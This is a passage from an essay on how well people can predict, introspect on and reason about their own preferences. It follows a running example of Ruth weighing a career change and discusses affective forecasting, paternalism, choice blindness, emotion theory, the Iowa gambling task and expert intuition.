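Other psychologists have questioned how large the bias is. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of it comes from the way researchers ask the questions. People asked to predict how they will feel if their candidate loses an election may predict how they will feel *about the election*. If the researchers later ask them how they feel in general, the answers will differ even if the prediction was accurate. When Levine's team asked about the event both times, people predicted the strength of their feelings much more accurately. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). The dispute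 matters less for Ruth than it may seem, because even if she can predict quite accurately how sad she will feel whenever she thinks about the colleagues she left, she also needs to know how often she will think about them.

Experience may help people predict how they will feel. In *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases*, which used virtual reality, participants predicted the intensity of their reactions more accurately for events that are common in everyday life. This evidence is only suggestive, because the link was no longer statistically significant when the researchers looked at pleasant and unpleasant events separately. If the link is real, people will judge rare, life-shaping choices less well than the ones they make every week.

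### A stranger's report

In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert, Wilson and two colleagues (2009) tested whether other people can make up for what a person's imagination lacks. They arranged five-minute speed dates between female and male students. As Time describes the experiment, some of the women saw a photograph of the man and a profile with his age, height, home town and favourite film, book and food. The others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. Every woman then predicted how much she would enjoy her date, went on it and rated how much she had enjoyed it.

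The women who knew only the other woman's rating predicted better, with errors about half as large, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. The result held in a second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would react to another student's evaluation of them. Yet both the participants and independent judges believed that information about the event would be more useful than information about someone else's reaction.

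Gilbert told the Harvard Gazette, in *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), that knowing how much someone else enjoyed an experience is better than "knowing anything about the experience itself". That is a broad conclusion to draw from 25 predictions about five-minute dates and a second laboratory task. A short profile also gave the women little information for imagining a date, and they might have predicted much better with an hour of conversation to go on.

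Asking others works because people react to most things in similar ways. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports Gilbert's view that asking them fails where their reactions vary widely. Most students probably agree about which men are pleasant company for five minutes, but engineers who move into piano restoration may disagree much more about whether the move was worth losing half their pay. Ruth would do well to ask several of them, especially those who had children and a mortgage.

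This doesn't mean that the other woman should have chosen the date. She supplied evidence, and the person going on the date made the prediction. Mill wanted people to have this kind of help, so the experiment is a problem for him only if people won't use it. Their confidence in the photograph and profile suggests that many won't. Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015) later argued that asking a stranger can be as good as asking a friend, so Ruth shouldn't reject a former engineer's report just because he doesn't know her.

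### Experiences nobody can assess beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices raise a more basic problem than inaccurate forecasts. She imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and love it, but they say you can't understand what it is like until you are one. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches you something you could not have learned without having it, such as the taste of a fruit unlike any you have eaten. It is *personally transformative* if it changes what you care about most. Paul thinks having a first child is often both.

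Paul's argument starts from the usual account of rational choice, in which a person assigns a value to each possible outcome, considers how likely it is and picks the option that does best overall. For choices about how to live, Paul thinks people base these values largely on what each outcome would be like for them. But someone who has never had a child cannot know what having their own would be like, so they cannot assign a value to that outcome. Better estimates of the probabilities don't help, because that value is still missing. And if parenthood changes what the person wants, they also have to decide whether their present or future wishes should count.

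This is a problem for the theory that a person's interests lie in their informed preferences. If Paul is right, everyone deciding whether to have a first child is as uninformed as the young man raised to be a monk, however much they read.

You could ask people who have already made the choice, as the women did before their speed dates. Paul answers that surveys of parents show how parents feel on average, and that you may not know which parents you resemble. She adds that if you decide by the survey, you give up choosing from your own point of view. Not knowing whom you resemble makes the survey less informative, for the reason Gilbert gave about varied reactions, but the survey can still be useful. Giving up your own point of view may be a real loss, but it doesn't make the survey less accurate. Paul suggests that people choose according to whether they want to discover the new life and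 who they would become in it.

*Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* proposes a way to test claims like Paul's. People deciding whether to have a child try to imagine how parenthood will feel, and research on affective forecasting measures how accurately they predict this. If they predicted it fairly well, parenthood would be less of a mystery beforehand than Paul thinks. But the test measures the value of an experience by the happiness it brings, and Paul thinks people may also value finding out what something is like, even when it is painful.

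Ruth's choice is only partly like this because, unlike someone deciding whether to become a parent, she could try the work first. She could learn a good deal about it by spending ten Saturdays in the workshop before resigning, but she wouldn't learn what it is like to live on half her salary or how the craft might change her over twenty years.

### Conly's case for paternalism

*Paternalism* means interfering with people for their own good. Sarah Conly defends it in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She accepts people's own long-term aims but argues that they often choose bad ways of achieving them. Most smokers, for example, want to live long and healthy lives and know that smoking kills, but they tend to think that they will escape harm or stop in time. Conly thinks warnings and education have too little effect on such mistakes because the biases behind them are part of how people think. She would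 have the state ban cigarettes, and she also defends measures such as compulsory saving for retirement.

Conly would allow a ban only if it prevents something that conflicts with people's own long-term aims, it works, its benefits exceed its costs, and it is the most efficient way to prevent the harm. Mill let a bystander seize the man on the unsafe bridge because the man didn't want to fall into the river, and Conly can likewise say that smokers don't want lung cancer. Mill would reply that smoking is more like crossing a bridge that is only risky, since many smokers never get the disease and some may think the pleasure worth the danger. Conly answers that a smoker who misjudges his own risk hasn't really weighed the pleasure against the danger.

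The evidence on forecasting gives her argument some support, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone else would choose better. An official who bans something has to know what the people affected want, how much they want it, and what they would do instead. He may also share their biases, and he has less reason than they do to care about the result.

How well outsiders know what someone values depends on the subject. In the two experiments of *Surrogate utility estimation by long-term partners and unfamiliar dyads*, people estimated how much another person valued various things. Long-term partners and relative strangers could both do this without simply assuming that the other person shared their tastes. Those who knew each other better were more accurate about lifestyle, but not about health. So a husband of thirty years may know which holiday his wife would prefer, but be no better than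 a stranger at predicting which medical treatment she would choose.

An official's lack of knowledge is a weaker objection to a ban on cigarettes than to a ban on changing jobs. To justify banning cigarettes, he needs to know that nearly all smokers want to avoid a disease. To decide for Ruth, he would need to know what the craft means to her, how well she copes with worries about money, and how much of her unease comes from the job. A general rule can't contain that information, and she could tell him only some of it if he asked.

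### Whether there is an inner chooser to consult

In a 2016 paper, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a different problem, with a method they call *preference purification* that many behavioural economists use to decide what is good for people. Economists who use this method accept that people's choices are inconsistent, so they can't treat every choice as a guide to the chooser's interests. They try to work out what the person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, attention or self-control, and treat that as what the person really wants. The method models a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell.

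Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner agent. In a well-known example, cafeteria customers tend to take whichever comes first on the counter, cake or fruit. A customer with unlimited powers of reasoning might still want cake more when it is in front of her, without making any error in logic or having a false belief about cake. If her desires depend on what she sees, an economist who treats the effect of the order as a mistake won't find a single true preference by removing her errors.

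Conly faces this difficulty too, because she has to say which of a person's conflicting wishes are their real aims. A smoker may care most about his health in the doctor's waiting room and most about a cigarette after dinner. Conly would follow the wish for health because it is stable and concerns his life as a whole, much as Parfit preferred global preferences in his case of addiction. That may be the right choice, but it rests on a view about which wishes should count, and correcting the mistakes in the smoker's thinking is not enough to establish that view. Philosophers who define a person's interests by what an idealised version of that person would advise face a related problem.

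The objection still allows that people make mistakes. If Ruth has misread her pension statement by a factor of ten, anyone can point this out without a theory of her inner self, and she will want to correct her list. The conflict between her list and her unease is different. She gives most weight to security at her kitchen table on a Wednesday, but to getting out on Sunday evening. An adviser who says that the real Ruth is the one at the kitchen table has taken a side, and would need some reason besides her having reasoned more carefully on the Wednesday.

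## How far introspection can be relied on

Ruth might look for that further reason in herself. On a Sunday evening she could ask what she is feeling at that moment, what led her to give the salary so much weight on her list, or whether she wants to leave. These questions all call for *introspection*, the ways a person forms beliefs about their own present experiences, motives and reasons. Someone may answer one of them well and another badly. Schwitzgebel (2007) points out in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* that not knowing why you chose a pair of socks is quite different from being wrong about the pain in your back. Evidence that people misjudge the causes of their choices therefore doesn't show that they misjudge their feelings, and neither kind of mistake shows that they don't know what they want.

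### Explaining a choice

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no access to the processes behind their choices. In one experiment, they asked shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In another experiment, students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" became more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that Tide was well known, or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices much as an onlooker would, by picking a plausible cause from common beliefs about why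 people do things.

The shoppers were wrong to say that position made no difference, but they may still have known how they chose. If they looked from left to right and kept the last pair unless an earlier one seemed better, they could have known they were following that rule without realising that it favoured the right-hand end. The experimenters had also picked influences that nobody would count as a reason, and a shopper could miss an influence of that kind and still know how much she cares about price.

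Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further in 2005 by secretly swapping what people had chosen. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes their design. Participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but in three trials he used a card trick to give them the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and about 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some people justified their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall called this *choice blindness*.

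The experimenters later tested choice blindness in a supermarket, where customers tasted two jams or two teas and then tasted their favourite again. *Magic on the Menu* explains that the jars had two ends, so the experimenters could turn them over and serve the other product. Customers detected no more than about a third of these swaps. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that other researchers have found choice blindness in moral decisions and in people's reports of their own symptoms.

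Researchers have also compared the reasons people give for choices they made with the reasons they give for choices they didn't make. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports no significant difference between the two in features such as certainty, detail and emotion. People can't remember reasons for a choice they never made, so a confident, detailed explanation is poor evidence that someone is remembering their reasons. They may still report their reasons for real choices accurately, because a true account and an invented one can sound alike.

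Some participants may have noticed a swap but kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 64 people who chose between photographs on a computer while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. In eight of the 30 trials, the computer then showed the picture they had rejected. Afterwards the researchers explained the swaps and asked participants which ones they remembered. Participants identified swaps they had not reported at the time, and their pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they had reported the swap. People may stay silent because they think they pressed the wrong key, or because it feels awkward to accuse an experimenter of cheating.

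Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people notice swaps without reporting them. The memory test supports them, although people who have just learned about the swaps may partly be guessing. The pupil measurements are weaker evidence, since people's pupils can widen without their being aware of anything. The experiment was also easier than the original because there was no sleight of hand and participants had five seconds to look at each picture before explaining their choice. So choice blindness is probably less common than the 13% figure suggests, though it may still occur when the options are similar and little depends on the choice, unlike Ruth's decision to leave the water company for the workshop.

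### Reporting how one weighed the options

The usual way to find out why someone made a choice is still to ask them, and *Self-Interpretability* (2025) extends this method to AI language models. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurate people's answers are. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. Each option had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers used statistical models of the choices to infer the weights each person had actually used, and compared these with the reported weights.

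The match was close, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. About half the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages for everyone else were still 0.75 and 0.82. People knew less about how they had turned weights into a choice, for example whether they had added everything up or taken a shortcut. Between 35% and 47% described their method correctly, compared with the one in six expected from guessing.

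Morris and colleagues also tested Nisbett and Wilson's suggestion that people explain themselves as an onlooker would. They showed other participants all of one person's choices and paid them according to how accurately they worked out the weights. If the original participants had only been drawing conclusions from their own behaviour, these observers should have done as well. Their average correlations were clearly lower, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Observers of similar age and background to the person they were judging did no better than the rest, which counts against the possibility that the original participants relied on private knowledge about themselves, such as a New Yorker knowing that she puts up with small flats.

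The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. The predictions may have been low partly because earlier researchers had assumed that everyone chooses by adding up weighted attributes. Only 40% of participants in the studies of homes did, and someone who truthfully reports using a shortcut will look mistaken to a researcher who assumes nobody uses one.

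However, the conditions favoured accuracy. The attributes were in front of the participants, they made the same kind of choice a hundred times, and the researchers had told them at the start to notice how they were choosing. Farber (2026), in a student thesis, found much less insight when 471 people made 27 choices between foods and ranked nine attributes by importance. Only 12.9% named the attribute that had mattered most in their choices, barely more than the roughly 11% expected from guessing. But 27 choices may be too few to show reliably which attribute mattered most.

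These findings are compatible with the stocking study, because people may know fairly well how they weigh the considerations they attend to and still miss influences they never thought to consider. Ruth can therefore put some trust in her account of how she weighed the items on her list, but she can't learn from it whether something missing from the list also affected her. She should be careful even about the items, because people's accuracy in Morris's studies ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and those who considered themselves insightful were not reliably more accurate.

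Morris and colleagues think their results weaken the case for steering people's choices from outside, to the extent that it rests on the belief that people don't know how they choose. But people can know how much weight they give each consideration and still weigh them badly, as Conly's smokers might.

### When listing reasons changes the preference

Looking for reasons may also change what a person prefers. In 1991 Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams, which trained tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, and the others answered unrelated questions. The ratings of students who hadn't given reasons agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55, compared with only 0.11 for students who had.

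Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, which may not be why they like something, and then adjust their opinion to fit those reasons. For example, a student may enjoy a jam without being able to say why, notice that it is lumpy, and decide that he doesn't like it.

Whether the students who gave reasons judged *worse* depends on the standard, since someone who enjoys the jam ranked 44th isn't mistaken about his own pleasure. A later experiment by Wilson, Schooler and others (1993) partly avoids this problem by measuring students' satisfaction with their own choices. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had listed reasons before choosing were less pleased with their poster when the researchers telephoned a few weeks later.

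The effect seems to depend on the task. In 2000 John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like some advertisements, but better at estimating quantities. This experiment and the one with posters were variations on the jam study, not exact repetitions. They give some support to the general idea, but don't show how large the original effect really is. That remains very uncertain because the jam study had only 49 students.

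Ruth had two weeks to think and knew far more about her job than the students knew about jam. But if Wilson and Schooler are right, the list may have drawn her towards staying partly because her salary and pension were easier to write down than her unease. She could have checked whether the list changed her mind by noting which way she leaned before she wrote it. A change might mean that writing the list had reminded her of something important, or that it had led her to overlook what she couldn't put into words.

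### Knowing one's present experience

Ruth may be unable to explain her unease, and in Schwitzgebel's view she could also be wrong about how it feels. He argues that people make gross mistakes about their current conscious experience, even when they are calm and reflect carefully, and he supports this with examples from emotion, vision and thought.

Schwitzgebel begins with emotion, asking questions that most readers will struggle to answer. Does joy always feel much the same, or is it sometimes a thrill and sometimes a warmth in the chest? Is there anything more to the feeling of anger than what happens in the body? He thinks people would know the answers if they could observe their emotions as easily as they observe their desks. When his wife tells him that he seems angry about doing the dishes again, he reflects sincerely, finds no anger and says so, but he is usually wrong, because she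 reads his face better than he introspects.

Most people Schwitzgebel asks believe that they see a wide area clearly at any one moment, perhaps a square foot of the desk. But the eye picks up fine detail only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Readers can test this by looking straight ahead and slowly moving a playing card in from the side. The card has to come surprisingly close to the centre before they can read its value. Schwitzgebel suspects that people overestimate the clear area because they look directly at each thing as they ask themselves whether it is clear. After trying such exercises, most of the people he has spoken to conclude that they were wrong about their own visual experience. Their earlier and later judgements conflict, so at least one of these introspective judgements must be mistaken.

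Schwitzgebel's evidence about thought comes from a 2002 seminar for philosophers of mind, where participants spent a week discussing whether thinking has an experience of its own, beyond the images, inner speech and feelings that accompany it. In a vote at the end, 17 said yes and eight said no. They had been thinking all week, so the evidence was always available to them. Unless people's minds differ enormously, one group was wrong about something it experiences constantly. Schwitzgebel suggests that people are confident about their experience largely because nobody can decisively prove them wrong.

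Bayne, in *Introspective Insecurity*, objects that these are all hard cases. Schwitzgebel himself admits that it would be difficult to go wrong about seeing bright red in good light, and one could use cases like that to conclude that introspection is reliable. We would need to know what makes the hard cases hard before generalising in either direction. Bayne also questions the examples. He points out that the card refutes people's general belief about their vision only if we can trust their reports that a card just off centre looks blurred. The philosophers at the seminar may have disagreed mainly about what to call an experience. People may struggle to classify a feeling because boredom, anxiety and irritation can blend into a mixture that no single word fits.

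Bayne explains the difference between easy and hard cases by proposing that some introspective judgements have outside support, which he calls *scaffolding*. Someone who judges that she is having the experience of seeing a red tomato is also inclined to judge that there is a red tomato in front of her, and she can use one judgement to adjust the other. Someone who only imagines a tomato has no such check. Bayne offers this as a small part of a full explanation.

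Bayne gives good reasons not to distrust introspection in general, but they help Ruth less. She can't compare a feeling of unease with something in front of her, any more than she could an imagined tomato. If Bayne is right about blended feelings, "unease" may be a fair description of a mixture of boredom, worry and tiredness, but she couldn't tell from that description which of them would go away if she left. Like Schwitzgebel, she might learn more by asking someone who sees her on Sunday evenings.

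The philosopher Declan Smithies (2013), in *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, accepts for the sake of argument that people often make mistakes about their experience. He holds that introspection still has a special status, because a person who believed exactly what their experience justified would never be wrong about the experience, though they could be wrong about the world. Suppose someone threatens you with a red-hot poker and then touches your neck with an ice cube, and you believe that you feel burning heat. In Smithies's view, your experience gave you reason to believe that your neck felt cold, and you failed to use that reason. Perception is different, because in a convincing illusion your experience itself gives you reason to believe something false.

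This may rescue part of Descartes's view that people have a special kind of access to their own minds, provided that reliabilism is false. If reliabilism is true, introspection could justify a false belief just as perception can. But this doesn't make anyone's introspection more accurate. If Ruth can't use the reason her experience gives her, she is as likely as before to misdescribe her unease.

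Introspection can also alter an experience. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Introspection, What?*, describes trying to identify what he was feeling while he wrote the essay. He noticed pursed lips and a tight chest, thought of his deadline, and concluded that he was anxious about it. He then wondered whether he had at first felt only a vague tension, partly from too much coffee, which became anxiety about the deadline because he had considered that explanation. Ruth's unease might likewise have become a dislike of her job when she first described it that way.

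### Saying what one wants

Some philosophers think this power to shape one's own mind explains why people have special authority over it. When someone says she wants to stay in her job, others normally take her word for it unless they have strong evidence against it. The traditional explanation is that she has a better view of her own mind than they do. Richard Moran argued in 2001 that this leaves out something important. He imagined a person who can observe all her beliefs and desires with complete accuracy but cannot affect them. She would know her mind only as a telepath might know someone else's, and something would be badly wrong with her as an agent.

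On Moran's account, a person normally finds out what she believes by considering what is true, and her conclusion *is* her belief. Wanting works in a similar way. If Ruth asks herself whether she wants to stay, she should consider whether staying is worth wanting, and she normally comes to want what she concludes is worth wanting. She can't want whatever she likes, because she has to answer to the reasons as she sees them. But because she is making up her mind, her authority doesn't depend on observing it accurately.

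McGeer, in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, agrees that this authority comes from people's power to shape their own minds, but puts more weight on what they do afterwards. Saying "I want to stay" commits a person to speaking and acting like someone who wants to stay. Other people rely on the statement to understand her, and they hold her to it. If her behaviour doesn't fit, she owes them an explanation, a change in behaviour, or a retraction. She can lose an argument about what she wants and still keep her authority if she responds in one of these ways.

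Moran and McGeer disagree about what happens when reasoning isn't enough. Moran thinks that someone who has to produce a desire in herself by training or with the help of friends is treating her mind as an object to be managed, and is alienated from that desire. McGeer thinks this kind of management is often sensible. A trainee pilot may know that she should trust her instruments and still feel drawn to follow her gut, so she does well to have a co-pilot who will remind her.

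McGeer's main example is Farebrother, a clergyman in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*. He loves Mary Garth but has resolved to help a younger man, Fred Vincy, marry her. When Fred starts gambling, Farebrother is tempted to let him ruin his chances. He keeps to his resolution partly by telling Fred about the temptation, which makes it harder to give in. McGeer finds this admirable, though Moran would have to count it as a weakness. She also warns that people whose feelings follow their reasoning too easily may be using that reasoning to deceive themselves.

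Suppose Ruth tells the friend who offered her the job, "I want to stay." If this is only an observation about herself, a year of miserable Sundays is evidence against it. On Moran's view, she has decided that staying is worth wanting. But she is still uneasy despite that conclusion, so hers is not the normal case he describes. On McGeer's view, she can still mean what she says if she is prepared to act on it, perhaps by taking on a long project at the water company and asking her sister to remind her why she stayed. If she keeps visiting the workshop and asking about vacancies, she should explain herself or take back what she said.

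The commitment view explains why Ruth's friend should let her speak for herself, even if he could predict her behaviour better than she can. It doesn't show that staying is good for her, since people can commit firmly to something that makes their lives worse. The view also fits intentions better than feelings, because Ruth can decide to stay but can't decide not to feel uneasy.

If Ruth commits herself too early and starts managing her unease before she knows what it is about, she may suppress evidence she needs. She also cannot count on her later preferences to correct a mistake. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites studies in which people came to like an option more after choosing it, and Grassi and colleagues mention reports that even a swapped choice can change what people prefer. If Ruth announces that she is staying and feels surer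 a month later, she may have discovered what she wanted all along, or the announcement may have made her want it.

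## Emotion and intuition as guides to action

Ruth's unease may be evidence about her job as well as about what she wants. Hume's view rules this out, but many philosophers of emotion now agree with Zagzebski that an emotion can fit or fail to fit its object. In their view, fear presents something as a threat, and anger presents someone as having done wrong. They disagree about what fear adds for a person who could simply have judged that there was a threat.

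One way to test their answers is to consider a *recalcitrant emotion*, which persists although it conflicts with the person's considered judgement. Thomason, in *How Should We Feel about Recalcitrant Emotions?*, gives the example of someone who sincerely believes that the spider on the bathroom floor is harmless but fears it anyway. Such cases are a problem for the theory, which goes back to the Stoics, that emotions are judgements. If fear were the judgement that the spider is dangerous, she would believe both that it is dangerous and that it isn't, but most people who are afraid of spiders don't contradict themselves in this way.

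### Three accounts of the fear

Sabine Döring and Christine Tappolet compare emotions to perceptions. On their account, fear makes a spider appear dangerous in something like the way that sight makes it appear black. In one visual illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. She doesn't contradict herself, because she no longer believes that the lines are unequal. Fear of a harmless spider could be an illusion of this kind. An emotion would then normally give a person some reason to believe that things are as they appear, but she could set that reason aside when she knew better.

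But people criticise themselves for fearing harmless spiders, and not for seeing the lines as unequal. Döring replies that a recalcitrant emotion breaks no rule of rationality. Tappolet thinks people ought to make their emotions more reliable, which is sensible advice if they can retrain their fears more easily than their eyesight.

Michael Brady gives emotions a smaller role. Someone who wakes at night, hears a noise and feels afraid will listen for another noise and check the door. In Brady's view, the fear only fixes her attention on a possible danger and makes her look for reasons to believe in it. If she finds a broken window, that is her reason to call the police, and the fear adds nothing to it. This explains what is wrong with fearing the spider, because the fear keeps a person looking for an answer she already has. The weakness of the account is that a search can fail for lack of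 time or skill. Thomason points out that people have left situations because they felt uneasy, with no concrete evidence of danger, and the situations really were unsafe. If their unease gave them no reason to leave, they were merely lucky. Brady could answer that their past experience of such feelings justified leaving, but many of them had probably never considered that experience.

Patricia Greenspan argues that an emotion keeps an evaluation in mind without the person having to think about it. A driver who drifts out of her lane, for example, feels a moment's anxiety and steers back without reviewing the consequences of a crash. Greenspan adds that emotions are pleasant or unpleasant, and that the discomfort of an unpleasant one gives a person a further reason to change her situation. She also says an emotion can be appropriate based on only part of the evidence. A patient waiting for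 a test result may reasonably feel worried when she thinks of one set of facts and hopeful when she thinks of another, though she couldn't reasonably hold two conflicting beliefs about her chances.

When a person is afraid of a harmless spider in the bathroom, the evaluation involved in her fear is wrong, so the fear is no evidence of danger. But being frightened is unpleasant, which gives her some reason to leave the bathroom and just as much reason to get over her fear.

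Thomason doubts that people can easily tell when a fear is mistaken. Greenspan described a man who fears a gentle dog because a rabid dog once attacked him. Philosophers often cite his fear as irrational, but Thomason thinks a man nearly killed by a dog has some reason to be uneasy around dogs. Someone afraid of a spider in the bathroom may fear it because it is creepy, in which case learning that it isn't venomous won't help. There may not even be a single standard for what is dangerous. A bear could badly injure a hiker but almost certainly won't. Driving is a real danger, yet most people think it would be irrational to fear it. Thomason concludes that a conflict between an emotion and a judgement does not show which is wrong.

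The three accounts have different implications for Ruth. If Döring and Tappolet are right, her unease is some evidence that the job is wrong for her, even though she can't say why. If Brady is right, her unease was a good reason to examine the job, but after a year of looking she should act on what she has found. If Greenspan is right, a year of miserable Sunday evenings counts against the job even if nothing else is wrong with it, provided that leaving would end the misery. She can't learn from any of the accounts how often feelings like hers are right.

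### The Iowa gambling task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio thought that people who lack certain emotional reactions make bad decisions even when their intelligence is intact. He based this on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. His explanation, the *somatic marker hypothesis*, is that experience links the thought of an option to a bodily reaction. When someone considers an option that has turned out badly before, the reaction works as an alarm. She may notice it as a gut feeling, or it may influence her without her noticing.

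He and his colleagues tested the idea with a card game, described in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005). Players start with a loan of $2,000 in play money and take cards from four decks. Every card in decks A and B wins $100, and every card in decks C and D wins $50, but some cards also carry a loss. Over ten cards, the losses total $1,250 in A or B and $250 in C or D, so players lose $250 overall from A or B and gain $250 from C or D. According to *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, five cards in ten carry a loss in A and C, but only one in ten does in B and D. Deck B is especially tempting because nine cards in ten win $100 with no loss, although the single loss of $1,250 is more than all ten cards win. Players start without knowing how the decks differ or that the game ends after 100 cards.

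During the game, the researchers measured the electrical conductance of the players' skin, which rises when people sweat. Healthy players began to sweat more in the few seconds before taking a card from a bad deck, and they gradually moved to the good ones. The patients sweated more after winning or losing, but not before taking a card, and they did badly. Like healthy players, they left a bad deck when it cost them money, but they went back to it sooner and more often. Several of them worked out which decks were bad and still chose from them.

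Bechara, Damasio and colleagues also stopped the game every so often and asked the players what they knew. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), they concluded that before healthy players knew which decks were good, they had already begun to prefer those decks and to sweat before bad choices. They suggested that unconscious signals guide people's choices before conscious knowledge does, and that without these signals, knowledge may not be enough to make good choices.

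### What the players knew

The original questions were vague. The researchers asked players to say all they knew about what was going on in the game and how they felt about it, so someone with a tentative idea might not have mentioned it. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, put those questions to 20 students and gave 20 others a detailed questionnaire. The second group had to rate each deck, estimate its average gain or loss, and name the deck they would pick if they could use only one for the rest of the game.

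Maia and McClelland got much the same results as Damasio's group when they used the original questions, but with the questionnaire, most players could identify one of the better decks when first asked, after 20 cards. Maia and McClelland counted a deck as better if it had done better for that player so far, because the cards are arranged so that the $100 decks are ahead early in the game. Almost everyone who was choosing well could also give estimates that would have justified the choice. By the 50th card, at least 80% of players knew that the $50 decks were better in the long run.

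*Performance Under Stress*, an eye-tracking study of the game, points out that detailed questions might have made the players think harder than they otherwise would have. But the two groups of students chose about equally well, so the questionnaire doesn't seem to have taught them much. Maia and McClelland didn't measure sweating, so they couldn't show whether it came before knowledge. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured both and concluded that players' choices improved after they gained knowledge, not after their bodies began to react differently to good and bad decks.

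This leaves little support for the claim that bodily reactions come before conscious knowledge. Damasio's group replied that their hypothesis never depended on that claim. They said its central claim is that emotional signals, conscious or not, help people act on what they know. Their main evidence came from outside the card game, from patients with largely intact intelligence but impaired emotional reactions. In experiments, those patients also failed to react emotionally to the implied meaning of social cues. Damasio's group counted the card game as further support, since some patients chose decks they knew to be bad. They added that Maia and McClelland's healthy students also knew which decks were best more reliably than they chose them.

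Maia and McClelland (2005) explained the results of the card game differently. A healthy player who isn't yet sure of the decks has good reason to keep trying all of them. The patients may have trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay, which hurts them in this game because the bad decks start well. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards to remove that early advantage, similar patients did about as well as healthy people. That is hard to explain if the patients lacked a signal that everyone needs to choose well. Damasio's group had argued that abandoning a choice also requires an emotional signal to stop, but Maia and McClelland cite evidence that the brain can send such a signal without involving the rest of the body. They claim to have shown only that the hypothesis isn't needed to explain how healthy people play the game, not that it is false. They think the rest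 of the evidence for it has other explanations too.

Emotional signals may help people act on what they know, but the card game doesn't establish that they do. Even if it did, a particular feeling could still be wrong. Damasio's group mention tasks in which patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people.

### When intuition earns trust

Players of the card game make a hundred choices and see the result of each at once. Few important decisions are like that, and psychologists who study expertise think the difference determines how far people should trust their intuitions. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions seemed remarkably good. They tried to settle their differences in a joint 2009 paper and found that they largely agreed. They argued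 that an intuition is usually a form of recognition, in which something in the situation resembles what the person has met before and brings an answer to mind. That answer is likely to be good if two conditions hold.

1. The environment is regular, meaning that signs the person can pick up are reliably connected with what happens next.
2. The person has had enough practice to learn those connections, with feedback that is prompt and clear.

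A regular environment may still involve luck. Poker players can't know the next card, but the odds are stable and good players learn them. Chess players and firefighters also meet both conditions reasonably well. People who pick shares or forecast politics years ahead do not, and long experience does little to improve their accuracy. It can still make them confident, so Kahneman and Klein advise against judging an intuition by how confident the person is.

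Robin Hogarth had earlier called environments *kind* when people learn the right lessons from feedback and *wicked* when feedback misleads them. His best-known example of a wicked environment is that of a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before any clear symptoms appeared. The doctor felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting the patients. The feedback he got was clear and fairly prompt, but it led him to trust a worthless skill.

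A nurse who thinks a patient is getting worse before any reading has changed has fairly good reason to trust her judgement, because illness tends to affect colour, breathing and alertness in regular ways, and she usually finds out within hours or days whether she was right. Kahneman and Klein discuss nurses in intensive care for newborn babies who could spot a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back. The nurses couldn't at first explain how, but when researchers asked them about particular cases, they described signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so their alarm would deserve less trust on an adult ward.

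Her feedback isn't perfect either. If a doctor treats the patient because of her warning and the patient recovers, she may never learn whether the warning was correct. But the doctor doesn't need to know exactly how reliable she is. Examining a patient takes a few minutes, and ignoring a real infection may be fatal, so a warning can be worth acting on even if most such warnings are false.

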